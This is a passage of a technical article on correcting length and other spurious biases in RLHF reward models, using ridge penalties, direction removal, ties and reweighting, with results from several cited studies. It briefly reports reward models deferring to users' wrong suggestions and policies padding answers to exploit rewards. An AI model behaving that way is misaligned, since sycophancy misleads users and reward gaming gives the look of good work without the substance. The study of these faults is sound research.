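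They used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss, without a separate reward model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from responses labelled good or bad. The table shows average accuracy when 10% and then 90% of the data contain the pattern.

| Task and planted pattern | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
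|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: all correct answers are between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: the preferred answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

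Making the pattern more common did the most harm when the pattern replaced the answer, and little harm when a response could follow the pattern and still be correct. Length is mostly the less harmful kind of pattern because a long answer can be correct, but that changes once the policy starts padding responses at the expense of content.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the models learned the pattern, because a model can add an irrelevant date to every correct answer without losing accuracy. Weight decay was also the same in every run, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped. The experiment does show that a strong spurious correlation in preference data doesn't necessarily make the resulting language model less accurate.

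### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on length inside reward models. They tested five: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

The mathematics test described earlier pairs an incorrect answer first with a correct one, then with a verbose rewrite of that correct answer. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases.

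To correct the bias, they looked for a direction in the reward model's activations that represents verbosity. They took the final-layer activations at the last token of each answer, averaged them separately over verbose and ordinary correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p. For a new response with activations h, they removed everything along this direction before calculating the score:

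h_new = h − (p·h)p

The change doesn't require retraining the reward model. If the model's scoring layer computes w·h, the change is equivalent to replacing w with w − (w·p)p. This sets the weight along p to zero and leaves the weights in all directions perpendicular to p unchanged, whereas ridge shrinks the weights in every direction.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer before and after this correction. The last column gives the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2.

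| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 0.61 → 0.07 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.27 → 0.31 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 0.47 → 0.50 |

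Before the correction, DeBERTa gave verbose answers higher scores and the four newer models gave them lower scores. The correction nearly closed this gap for DeBERTa, but left the model no better than chance at mathematics. It also greatly reduced the gap for three of the newer models, but the improvement for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. Some of the newer models' original penalty may have been justified, because rewriting an answer to be much longer can also make it less clear.

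Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with almost all of the gain coming from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, with newly calculated directions and an adjustment for length, the corrected models' choices beat the original models' in four of five cases. The exception was the Allen Institute model, whose corrected version had a win rate of 46.2%.

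The same method reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Removing the direction corresponding to uncertainty almost eliminated the drop. Removing directions for an answer's position in a list also reduced position bias in many cases, but not in every model.

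### How a reward model can penalise verbosity and still favour long answers

The four newer models penalised verbose mathematics answers, yet their rewards correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2. These results are compatible because only the mathematics test holds correctness fixed.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of quality and subtracts 0.1 points per hundred words. If quality rises by an average of 0.3 units per hundred words across the benchmark's responses, the reward rises by an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points per hundred words. Lengthening an answer without improving it still lowers its reward by 0.1 points for each hundred words added.

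The benchmark correlation also pools different prompts, and some prompts may lead to both longer answers and higher scores. This seems to matter for the Allen Institute model, whose correlation was 0.37 across RewardBench 2 but −0.06 among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt.

Pooling cannot fully explain the correlation between reward and length in Skywork's Llama model, which was still 0.13 within AlpacaEval prompts. Within mathematics problems, the correlation was only 0.02, so the model's sensitivity to length may depend on the type of prompt.

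For the newer models, removing the verbosity direction slightly raised the benchmark correlation, as we would expect if the direction carried a penalty on long answers. A developer who looked only at that correlation would think the correction had made length bias worse.

### Length effects that depend on the prompt

In the linear model, an extra hundred words adds the same amount to every rating. But people may want the extra words when they ask for an explanation and not when they look up a date.

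*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated preferences from 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses from two models. Its preference model gives length a weight that varies with both the prompt and the user, and the estimates showed that users differ in their taste for length. The paper used these estimates to choose among ten models' responses. Choosing by prompt alone was predicted to win 54% of comparisons against always using the best single model, and choosing by both the prompt and the user's tastes was predicted to win 65%. These gains come from all the preferences in the model, including the value users place on accuracy, so they don't show how much length contributes.

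A reward model can learn that length matters more for some prompts than others, but a penalty may remove this distinction first. Suppose an extra unit of length is worth 0.4 points for explanations and −0.2 for factual lookups. With equal numbers of each, we can write the weight on length as

0.1 + 0.6h

where h is 0.5 for explanations and −0.5 for lookups. If length has variance 1, the feature h × length has variance 0.25. Ridge with λ = 1 halves the 0.1 but reduces the 0.6 to one-fifth, which gives 0.05 + 0.12h. The reward is then 0.11 points per unit for explanations and −0.01 for lookups. The penalty has removed nearly all of the useful dislike of long lookups while keeping half of the general bonus for length.

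Differences between users are harder to learn. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings of 29,347 responses by 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset. People who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. But people had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate individual weights well. Adding personal information improved prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model without it gained 1.11. A developer tuning for accuracy would therefore have little reason to include user differences, even though they exist.

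### When raters reward length and quality together

The theorem also assumes that causal and confounding weights point in unrelated directions. This is doubtful if raters tend to reward length and quality together. Lamparth and colleagues argue that spurious features correlate with one another and that each carries some information about quality.

The confounding weights Γ are the sum of a part parallel to the causal weights β and a part perpendicular to them. Adding the parallel part multiplies every causal weight by the same number, which leaves all rankings unchanged if that number is positive. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ridge can only rescale the fitted weights, so it can correct the parallel part but not the perpendicular part, which does change rankings.

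Suppose Γ = 0.5β. Confounding strength is then 1/3, and a penalty of λ = 0.5 recovers the causal weights exactly. If Γ had the same norm but was orthogonal to β, confounding strength would be 0.2 and the best penalty 0.25. When length and quality go together, the best penalty under the theorem can therefore be stronger even though the rankings need less correction.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two ways to correct for length, balancing the data by length and separating length from the rest of the reward. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

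Sycophancy is a clearer example of useful and harmful signals pointing the same way. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Removing the direction for agreement with the user made Skywork's Qwen 8B reward model accept fewer wrong suggestions on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, with the rate falling from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, its rate of accepting the correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%, because the direction represents agreement in general, whether or not the user is right.

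Fein and colleagues therefore divide biases into those that a linear correction can reduce, such as length, uncertainty and position, and those that resist it. They place sycophancy in the resistant group, along with a tendency to reward text typical of particular language models. The evidence for putting the second bias in that group is less clear. When they trained classifiers to detect model style from the activations, removing a single direction reduced the classifiers' accuracy to near chance for four of the five reward models, so this bias looks more like one that a linear correction could reduce.

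### How much of the activations length explains

Ridge shrinks a feature according to its variance, so its effect on the length feature depends on how much of the variation in a reward model's activations comes from length. No published work seems to have measured this share.

Other figures show how much of the variance in reward scores length accounts for. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward for five responses to each of 5,000 prompts, so length accounts for about 10% of the variance in scores. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, length accounts for between 7% and 37% of the variance in ranks on RewardBench 2, based on the squared correlations. Among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation averaged 0.10 in absolute value, or about 1% of the variance.

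Fein and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell verbose from ordinary answers using the models' activations. The AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random verbose answer above a random ordinary one, was 0.84 for DeBERTa and at least 0.996 for the newer models. After they removed one direction from the activations, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.66 for four models but was still 0.77 for the smallest Skywork model, which seems to represent length along several directions.

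A classifier can separate verbose answers from ordinary ones with an AUC near 1 even when length accounts for little of the variance in the activations. Suppose the two groups differ by 1 unit on average along some direction, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier can separate them almost perfectly, but with equal numbers of each, the variance along this direction is only 0.26, a tiny share if the total variance of the activations were 4,000. A developer would need to measure the variance along this direction to predict how ridge affects length.

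Such a measurement should compare responses to the same prompt. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) gives an example from a language model that is not a reward model. A score based on the model's attention heads correlated at −0.76 with response length when the researchers pooled several types of prompt, but length explained only 1% of the variance among responses to a single type. Those responses were all short, which limited how much length could explain, but most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts.

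### Estimating confounding strength from activations

The estimator by Rendsburg and colleagues could in principle use a reward model's activations as features. It needs more data points than features, so 400,000 comparisons would be plenty for 4,096 activations. Its other requirements are harder to meet. It was designed for numerical outcomes rather than choices, and it assumes that the causal weights have no preferred direction.

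Fine-tuning is likely to violate the second requirement because it changes the activations to make them predict the choices. If training increases the variance along the direction that determines the reward, the fitted weights will lie mostly in a high-variance direction. The estimator tests for confounding in low-variance directions, so it could estimate almost no confounding even if length entered the reward through a hidden common cause.

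Using activations from the original language model, before it has learned from any preferences, would avoid this problem. Researchers could first check whether the estimator recovers a known amount of confounding from artificial ratings of real responses. There is no reason to trust it on real ratings if it fails this check, and even if it passes, its accuracy on them would still depend on whether their hidden causes resemble the artificial ones.

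## Corrections aimed at the confounded feature itself

A ridge penalty applies the same coefficient to every weight. A developer who suspects that a particular feature is confounded can instead change how the reward model learns or uses that feature, but this requires knowledge that ordinary preference comparisons don't provide.

In the earlier example of 100 comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer, raters usually chose the longer answer, and a Bradley–Terry fit gave a weight of 0.9 to being correct and 1.3 to being longer. The table uses those comparisons as training data and shows the weights after four possible changes. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in length, and a coin toss decides the winner.

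| Change | Weight on being correct | Weight on being longer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Add 100 ties | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Count twice the 16 comparisons that a shorter, correct answer won | 1.24 | 0.95 |
| Add 100 comparisons of equal length, all won by the correct answer | 2.17 | 2.05 |

No ridge penalty corrects the rankings here. Raters chose the wrong answer in 24 of the 40 comparisons where it was longer, so the fitted model scores the longer wrong answer above the correct one. Ridge shrinks that difference towards zero without reversing it.

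The last three changes put correctness ahead of length, so the reward model always picks the correct answer, but its agreement with the original raters falls from 78% to 70%. A developer who judged these changes by held-out accuracy would reject all three.

### Mean bias and correlation

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how a spurious feature gets weight. They define a feature as spurious if changing it while holding quality fixed would not change people's preferences. They mainly study DPO but show that the same formulas apply to linear reward models.

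Suppose the differences in reward are small, so that the logistic function is close to a straight line. Let μ_Q and μ_L be the winner's average lead over the loser in quality and length. Let s_Q and s_L be the variances of the differences between the two responses, and c their covariance. With unlimited data and no penalty, the weights satisfy

s_Q·w_Q + c·w_L = 2μ_Q

c·w_Q + s_L·w_L = 2μ_L

and the weight on length is therefore

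w_L = 2(s_Q·μ_L − c·μ_Q) / (s_Q·s_L − c²)

Moya and colleagues call the first term mean bias, because it comes from winners being longer on average. They call the second term correlation leakage. Correlation leakage differs from the leakage described earlier, which requires a penalised or misspecified fit.

They state in Theorem 4.1 that the weight on length is "generically" non-zero if either μ_L or c is non-zero. The exceptions are cases where the two terms cancel exactly, which have probability zero if the averages and covariances are chosen at random.

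### When the two terms cancel

Raters do not produce these averages at random, however. Suppose they follow a Bradley–Terry model, judge only quality, and the features measure all of it. Let w* be the true weight on quality. For small differences, a response that is better by d_Q wins with probability of about 1/2 + w*·d_Q/4. The winner's average leads are then

μ_Q = ½·s_Q·w* and μ_L = ½·c·w*

The weight on length is zero because s_Q·μ_L and c·μ_Q both equal ½·s_Q·c·w*. Winners are longer on average only because they are better, and the quality feature already accounts for that.

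With variances of 1, a covariance of 0.5 and w* = 1, the average leads are 0.5 for quality and 0.25 for length. Mean bias adds 0.67 to the length weight and correlation leakage subtracts 0.67, so the two cancel. This result doesn't depend on the straight-line approximation, because with unlimited data an unpenalised logistic fit recovers the true weights whenever the model is correct and no feature is an exact combination of the others.

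The theorem's exception therefore includes the textbook case that satisfies its own definition of a spurious feature. A weight on length can remain if at least one of these conditions fails:

- Raters respond only to quality. If they also like length, the weight reflects rater bias.
- The features measure all of quality, and no hidden common cause affects both length and the choice.
- The score has the right form. If extra quality matters less and less, a straight line can leave a pattern that length helps to explain.
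- Training reaches an unpenalised solution. Ridge and early stopping can move weight from quality to length.
- Length and quality sometimes vary separately.

One of the simulations by Moya and colleagues fits the fourth condition. Raters used only the quality features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights overshot their predicted final value, then drifted down, but were still above it when training stopped after 15,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to rewards growing too large for the linear approximation. But the first steps of training move each feature's weight in proportion to the average amount by which the preferred response exceeds the rejected one on that feature, so length gains weight early even if its final weight should be zero.

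The fifth condition fails in the small demonstration of reward learning. One quality feature and the spurious feature always differ together, so the comparisons can't separate them. Gradient descent from zero splits the weight equally between the two features.

### When the features miss part of quality

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because no list of features captures everything that makes an answer good. Suppose the reward model's only inputs are length and a noisy measure of quality. If true quality, length and the noise each have variance 1, and true quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights for predicting quality are 0.43 on the noisy measure and 0.29 on length.

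Length is useful in this fit because it carries information that the noisy measure misses. The two together explain 57% of the variation in true quality, while the noisy measure alone explains 50%. If a policy starts padding its answers and length becomes unrelated to quality, the reward model that uses both explains only 41%, while the one that uses only the noisy measure still explains 50%. A developer therefore has to know whether the link between length and quality will persist through training, and can't learn this from comparisons from the original source.

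Moya and colleagues separate error after deployment into error from limited data, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and error from the change in distribution, which remains even with unlimited data from the original source.

### Ties as a penalty on length

To reduce the second error, they add ties to the training data. For a tie whose two responses differ in reward by m, the average loss over the two possible winners is

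−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m) ≈ log 2 + m²/8

Both responses have the same quality, so m is the length weight times the difference in length. The tie therefore penalises the square of the length weight and does not directly penalise quality.

If quality and length are uncorrelated, ties multiply the length weight by

f·s_L / (f·s_L + (1 − f)·t)

where f is the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data and t is the variance of the length difference among ties. With 30% ties and equal variances, the factor is 0.7. If ties have five times the variance, it falls to 0.32, so a few ties with large differences in length can do the work of many with small ones.

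The next table compares a ridge penalty on both weights with a penalty on length alone, again with the noisy measure of quality. It uses squared error, as in the earlier ridge examples.

| Penalty strength | Both weights: quality, length | Ratio of length to quality | Length only: quality, length | Ratio of length to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.47, 0.13 | 0.29 |
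| 10 | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.49, 0.02 | 0.05 |

Uniform ridge helps here, but it can't reduce the ratio below 0.5, the ratio of the features' covariances with quality. The targeted penalty can bring the ratio as close to zero as the developer likes. As it does so, the quality weight rises towards 0.5, the value it would have if length were not a feature.

Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with five quality features and five spurious ones. As they added ties, the quality weights moved about 80% of the way to the values they would have had without any spurious features. The method also worked when the ties differed slightly in quality, as long as they differed far more in the spurious features.

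### Experiments with hotel recommendations

Their test on a language model used invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but were associated with the better hotel in the training data. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 comparisons, then tested it with the association intact, removed or reversed.

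Each informative tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, one given the most attractive irrelevant attributes and the other the least attractive, with the winner chosen at random. In uninformative ties, the irrelevant attributes still followed quality, so they differed little between the two hotels.

| Training data | Association intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
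| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both sets of ties helped. When the association was removed, uninformative ties did almost as well as informative ones, which suggests that part of the benefit came from general regularisation. The researchers suggest that the random labels had this regularising effect. They did not include a run with a stronger uniform penalty, which would have shown how much of the gain requires targeting.

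They set the share of ties at 30% without tuning it. In separate runs, accuracy with the association reversed rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data. About half of this gain came from the first 10% of ties. Held-out accuracy would have been a poor guide to the right share of ties, since informative ties hardly changed it.

A second experiment used small neural networks whose only input was a scrambled mixture of the features. Accuracy under a reversed association rose from about 25% to about 70% when a quarter of the training data were ties. The quality features in this simulation were noisy, so the spurious features carried extra information about quality, as in the example above.

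### Choosing which ties to add

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask which ties are worth adding when a developer can use only a few. They first train a model on ordinary comparisons alone, then use it to score a pool of candidate ties.

The simpler of their two rules picks the ties with the largest absolute difference in reward. These are the pairs where the current model most strongly prefers one of two equally good responses. If the spurious features of the ties are normally distributed and vary in the same pattern as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

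m·tanh(m/2)

where m is the difference in reward. In the invented reward model that gives 0.3 points per hundred words, 300 words of padding create a difference of 0.9 points, and 50 words create one of 0.15. The first tie is worth about 34 times as much as the second. A tie to which the model already gives equal rewards is worth nothing.

The other rule estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much a small weight on that tie would reduce the model's reliance on the spurious features. It accounts for how the quality weights readjust as the spurious ones change. In a linear simulation, the estimates differed from the measured reductions by 4.2%. This rule needs gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, whereas the simpler rule needs only the rewards.

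The researchers tested both rules on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety task. In the safety task, the safe response always won and usually contained more copies of an emoji, and each tie paired a safe response with the same text without the emojis. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Task and test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest reward differences | All 2,000 ties |
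|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, association removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, association reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, association removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Selection clearly helps when the number of ties is limited. On hotels, the simpler rule did about as well as selecting by influence, and it did better on emojis. Selection also beat random choice in a repeat with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, but this was a single run.

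A model that learned to prefer fewer emojis would also score well when the association is reversed, which could be mistaken for success. The test with the association removed helps rule this out, because such a model would do no better when emojis carry no information.

In these experiments, a developer who chose between no ties and the full pool by held-out accuracy would have rejected the correction in three of the four settings. With the association intact, adding the full pool lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% in the linear simulation, from 83.7% to 82.8% in a small neural network and from 96.1% to 92.6% on the emoji task. Accuracy rose only on hotels, from 97.8% to 97.9%.

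Moya, Matlia and colleagues instead report results for a range of tie budgets and leave the choice open. They kept their ordinary penalties fixed, at zero for the linear and language models and 0.01 for the small network. Like the hotel experiment, this work does not show whether a stronger uniform penalty could have worked as well as the ties.

### Retraining or continuing

A developer with a finished reward model might prefer to keep training it with ties rather than start again. On the hotel task with a reversed association, continuing worked better with 100 ties, at 67.3% against 55.9%. With all 2,000 ties, starting again worked much better, at 95.3% against 80.2%.

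Continued training raised accuracy but also increased the average squared difference in reward between tied hotels, from 27.4 to 32.8, while fresh training reduced it to 0.48. This measure depends on the scale of the rewards. Continued training may have enlarged reward differences due to quality even more, which would improve the rankings despite the larger differences between ties. Dividing the measure by the overall spread of rewards would help test this explanation.

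### Who decides that two responses are equal

Using ties moves the difficult judgement from training to data collection. In both sets of experiments, the researchers knew the true quality of every hotel. A developer with real responses would have to decide which pairs contain two equally good responses.

Asking the original raters to identify ties could preserve the bias. A rater who gives 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.3 per hundred words would score a correct answer and a wrong one that is 267 words longer equally. Labelling that pair as a tie would teach the reward model the same trade-off between correctness and length. The developer needs ties based on something other than overall preference, such as pairs of answers with the same checked content but different amounts of padding.

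Mistakes in the pool do more harm when ties are selected by their difference in reward. If padding introduces an error, the reward model may correctly score the original much higher. The rule would then select this false tie early, and training on it would weaken a correct preference. The way the hotel and emoji ties were constructed avoided this problem, but automatic rewrites of real answers might not.

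*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create ties without naming a feature. For each prompt, the method takes two answers to other prompts in the dataset and treats them as equally good. This discourages rewards for features that have nothing to do with the prompt, which may include length and formatting. But as Moya, Matlia and colleagues point out, the two answers generally differ in content too, so the tie also acts on the quality weights. Their theory therefore does not cover this method.

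### Rewriting content and length separately

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create new comparisons by changing either the length or the content of a response. They change length by adding or removing filler, repeated sentences and redundant phrases, and change content by removing details or substituting information while keeping the length about the same. They sort lengths into five bins and use a classifier to check whether the meaning has changed.

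The method first looks for comparisons in which length determined which answer the reward model scored higher. The invented reward model gives a wrong answer of 400 words a score of 1.2 and a correct answer of 100 words a score of 1.1. Cutting the wrong answer to 100 words lowers its score to 0.3, and lengthening the correct one to 400 words raises its score to 2.0. Either change alone puts the correct answer ahead. Kim and colleagues treat a comparison as biased if more than half of its rewritten versions reverse the original ranking.

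They then add a comparison in which the shortened answer loses to its rival. They also add comparisons in which an original response beats a version of similar length with worse content. They report less length bias in the reward and more concise responses from the trained policy. A fixed threshold decides which comparisons count as biased, so held-out accuracy does not determine this part of the correction.

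The new winner in a biased comparison depends on how the reward model scores the rewritten answers. If the model scores content incorrectly even when the answers are equal in length, the new label will reflect that error. Shortening an answer can also remove useful information without the classifier detecting the loss.

Unlike ties, comparisons between answers of equal length directly affect only the quality weight in a linear model, because the difference in length is zero. The length weight still changes, because training refits both weights together. In the opening table, adding 100 of these comparisons put correctness ahead of length but also raised the length weight from 1.30 to 2.05. The reward model then ranks correct answers above longer wrong ones but still favours the longer of two equally good answers. A developer worried about padding would need to add ties as well or remove the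 biased comparisons from the original data.

### Reweighting existing comparisons

Changing the weight of existing comparisons avoids writing new responses. In the opening example, raters chose a shorter, correct answer 16 times. Counting those comparisons twice was enough to put correctness ahead of length, and counting each 13.5 times would bring the length weight to zero. However, any errors in those 16 labels would then count 13.5 times too.

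Real comparisons rarely come with labels for correctness, so the developer needs another way to find the useful ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet, whose reward model did poorly when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, use susceptibilities in *Patterning in Practice*. A susceptibility measures how a small change in the data would affect a given behaviour of the model. They give more weight to comparisons that push the behaviour in the desired direction and less to those that push it the other way.

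This resembles the influence rule for ties, but the candidates are ordinary comparisons with human labels. The developer doesn't need pairs of equal quality, but does need to specify how the reward model should behave. If the target is equal treatment of long and short answers, the result will be wrong for prompts where longer answers are better. Reweighting also can't supply missing evidence, such as examples of raters choosing a shorter answer when the data contains none.

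### Changing neurons and enforcing invariance

Shinoda and colleagues change the activations of neurons linked to a bias while the reward model scores a response, without altering the training data. The developer needs examples that show which neurons respond to the biased feature, much as Fein and colleagues needed verbose and ordinary answers to find a length direction.

The effect depends on what else those neurons represent. Suppose a neuron's activation equals length plus half of quality, and the scoring layer gives it a weight of 0.3. Fixing the activation at a constant removes a reward of 0.3 per unit of length, but also 0.15 per unit of quality. Ridge would shrink both contributions along with every other weight. Fixing the activation leaves the other neurons alone, but it can't separate two features within one neuron.

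In invariance-based training, the developer instead lists changes that should not affect the reward and trains the reward model to give the same score with or without them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) propose such a method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* to address several shortcuts at once, including verbosity and sycophancy.

Training on ties has a similar effect, since the loss grows with the square of the difference in reward. Both approaches depend on choosing the right changes to answers, because the reward should stay the same when someone pads an answer but not when someone adds a missing step to a set of instructions.

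### Removing too much

Bu and colleagues' two corrections, length balancing and a separate output for length, ignore this distinction. Both lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

A reward with prompt-dependent length weights would behave the same way. In the earlier example, an extra unit of length added 0.4 points for explanations and subtracted 0.2 for factual lookups. Setting the length weight to zero everywhere removes both the useful preference for longer explanations and the useful penalty on long lookups. Subtracting the average of 0.1 would leave weights of 0.3 and −0.3, which keeps both preferences but gets neither weight exactly right.

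Ties can preserve the distinction between added information and padding if the developer builds them from padding and the reward model can detect information separately from length. The developer would then tie an explanation with a version that repeats itself, but not with a version that adds an example. Balancing by length doesn't let the developer treat these cases differently, because it uses only word counts and the raters' decisions.

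A developer can't use held-out accuracy to decide when to stop strengthening a correction, because accuracy can fall both when the correction fixes every ranking and when it goes too far. The developer would need separate results for prompts where extra length adds information and prompts where it is only padding, with labels that don't come from the same raters' overall preferences.
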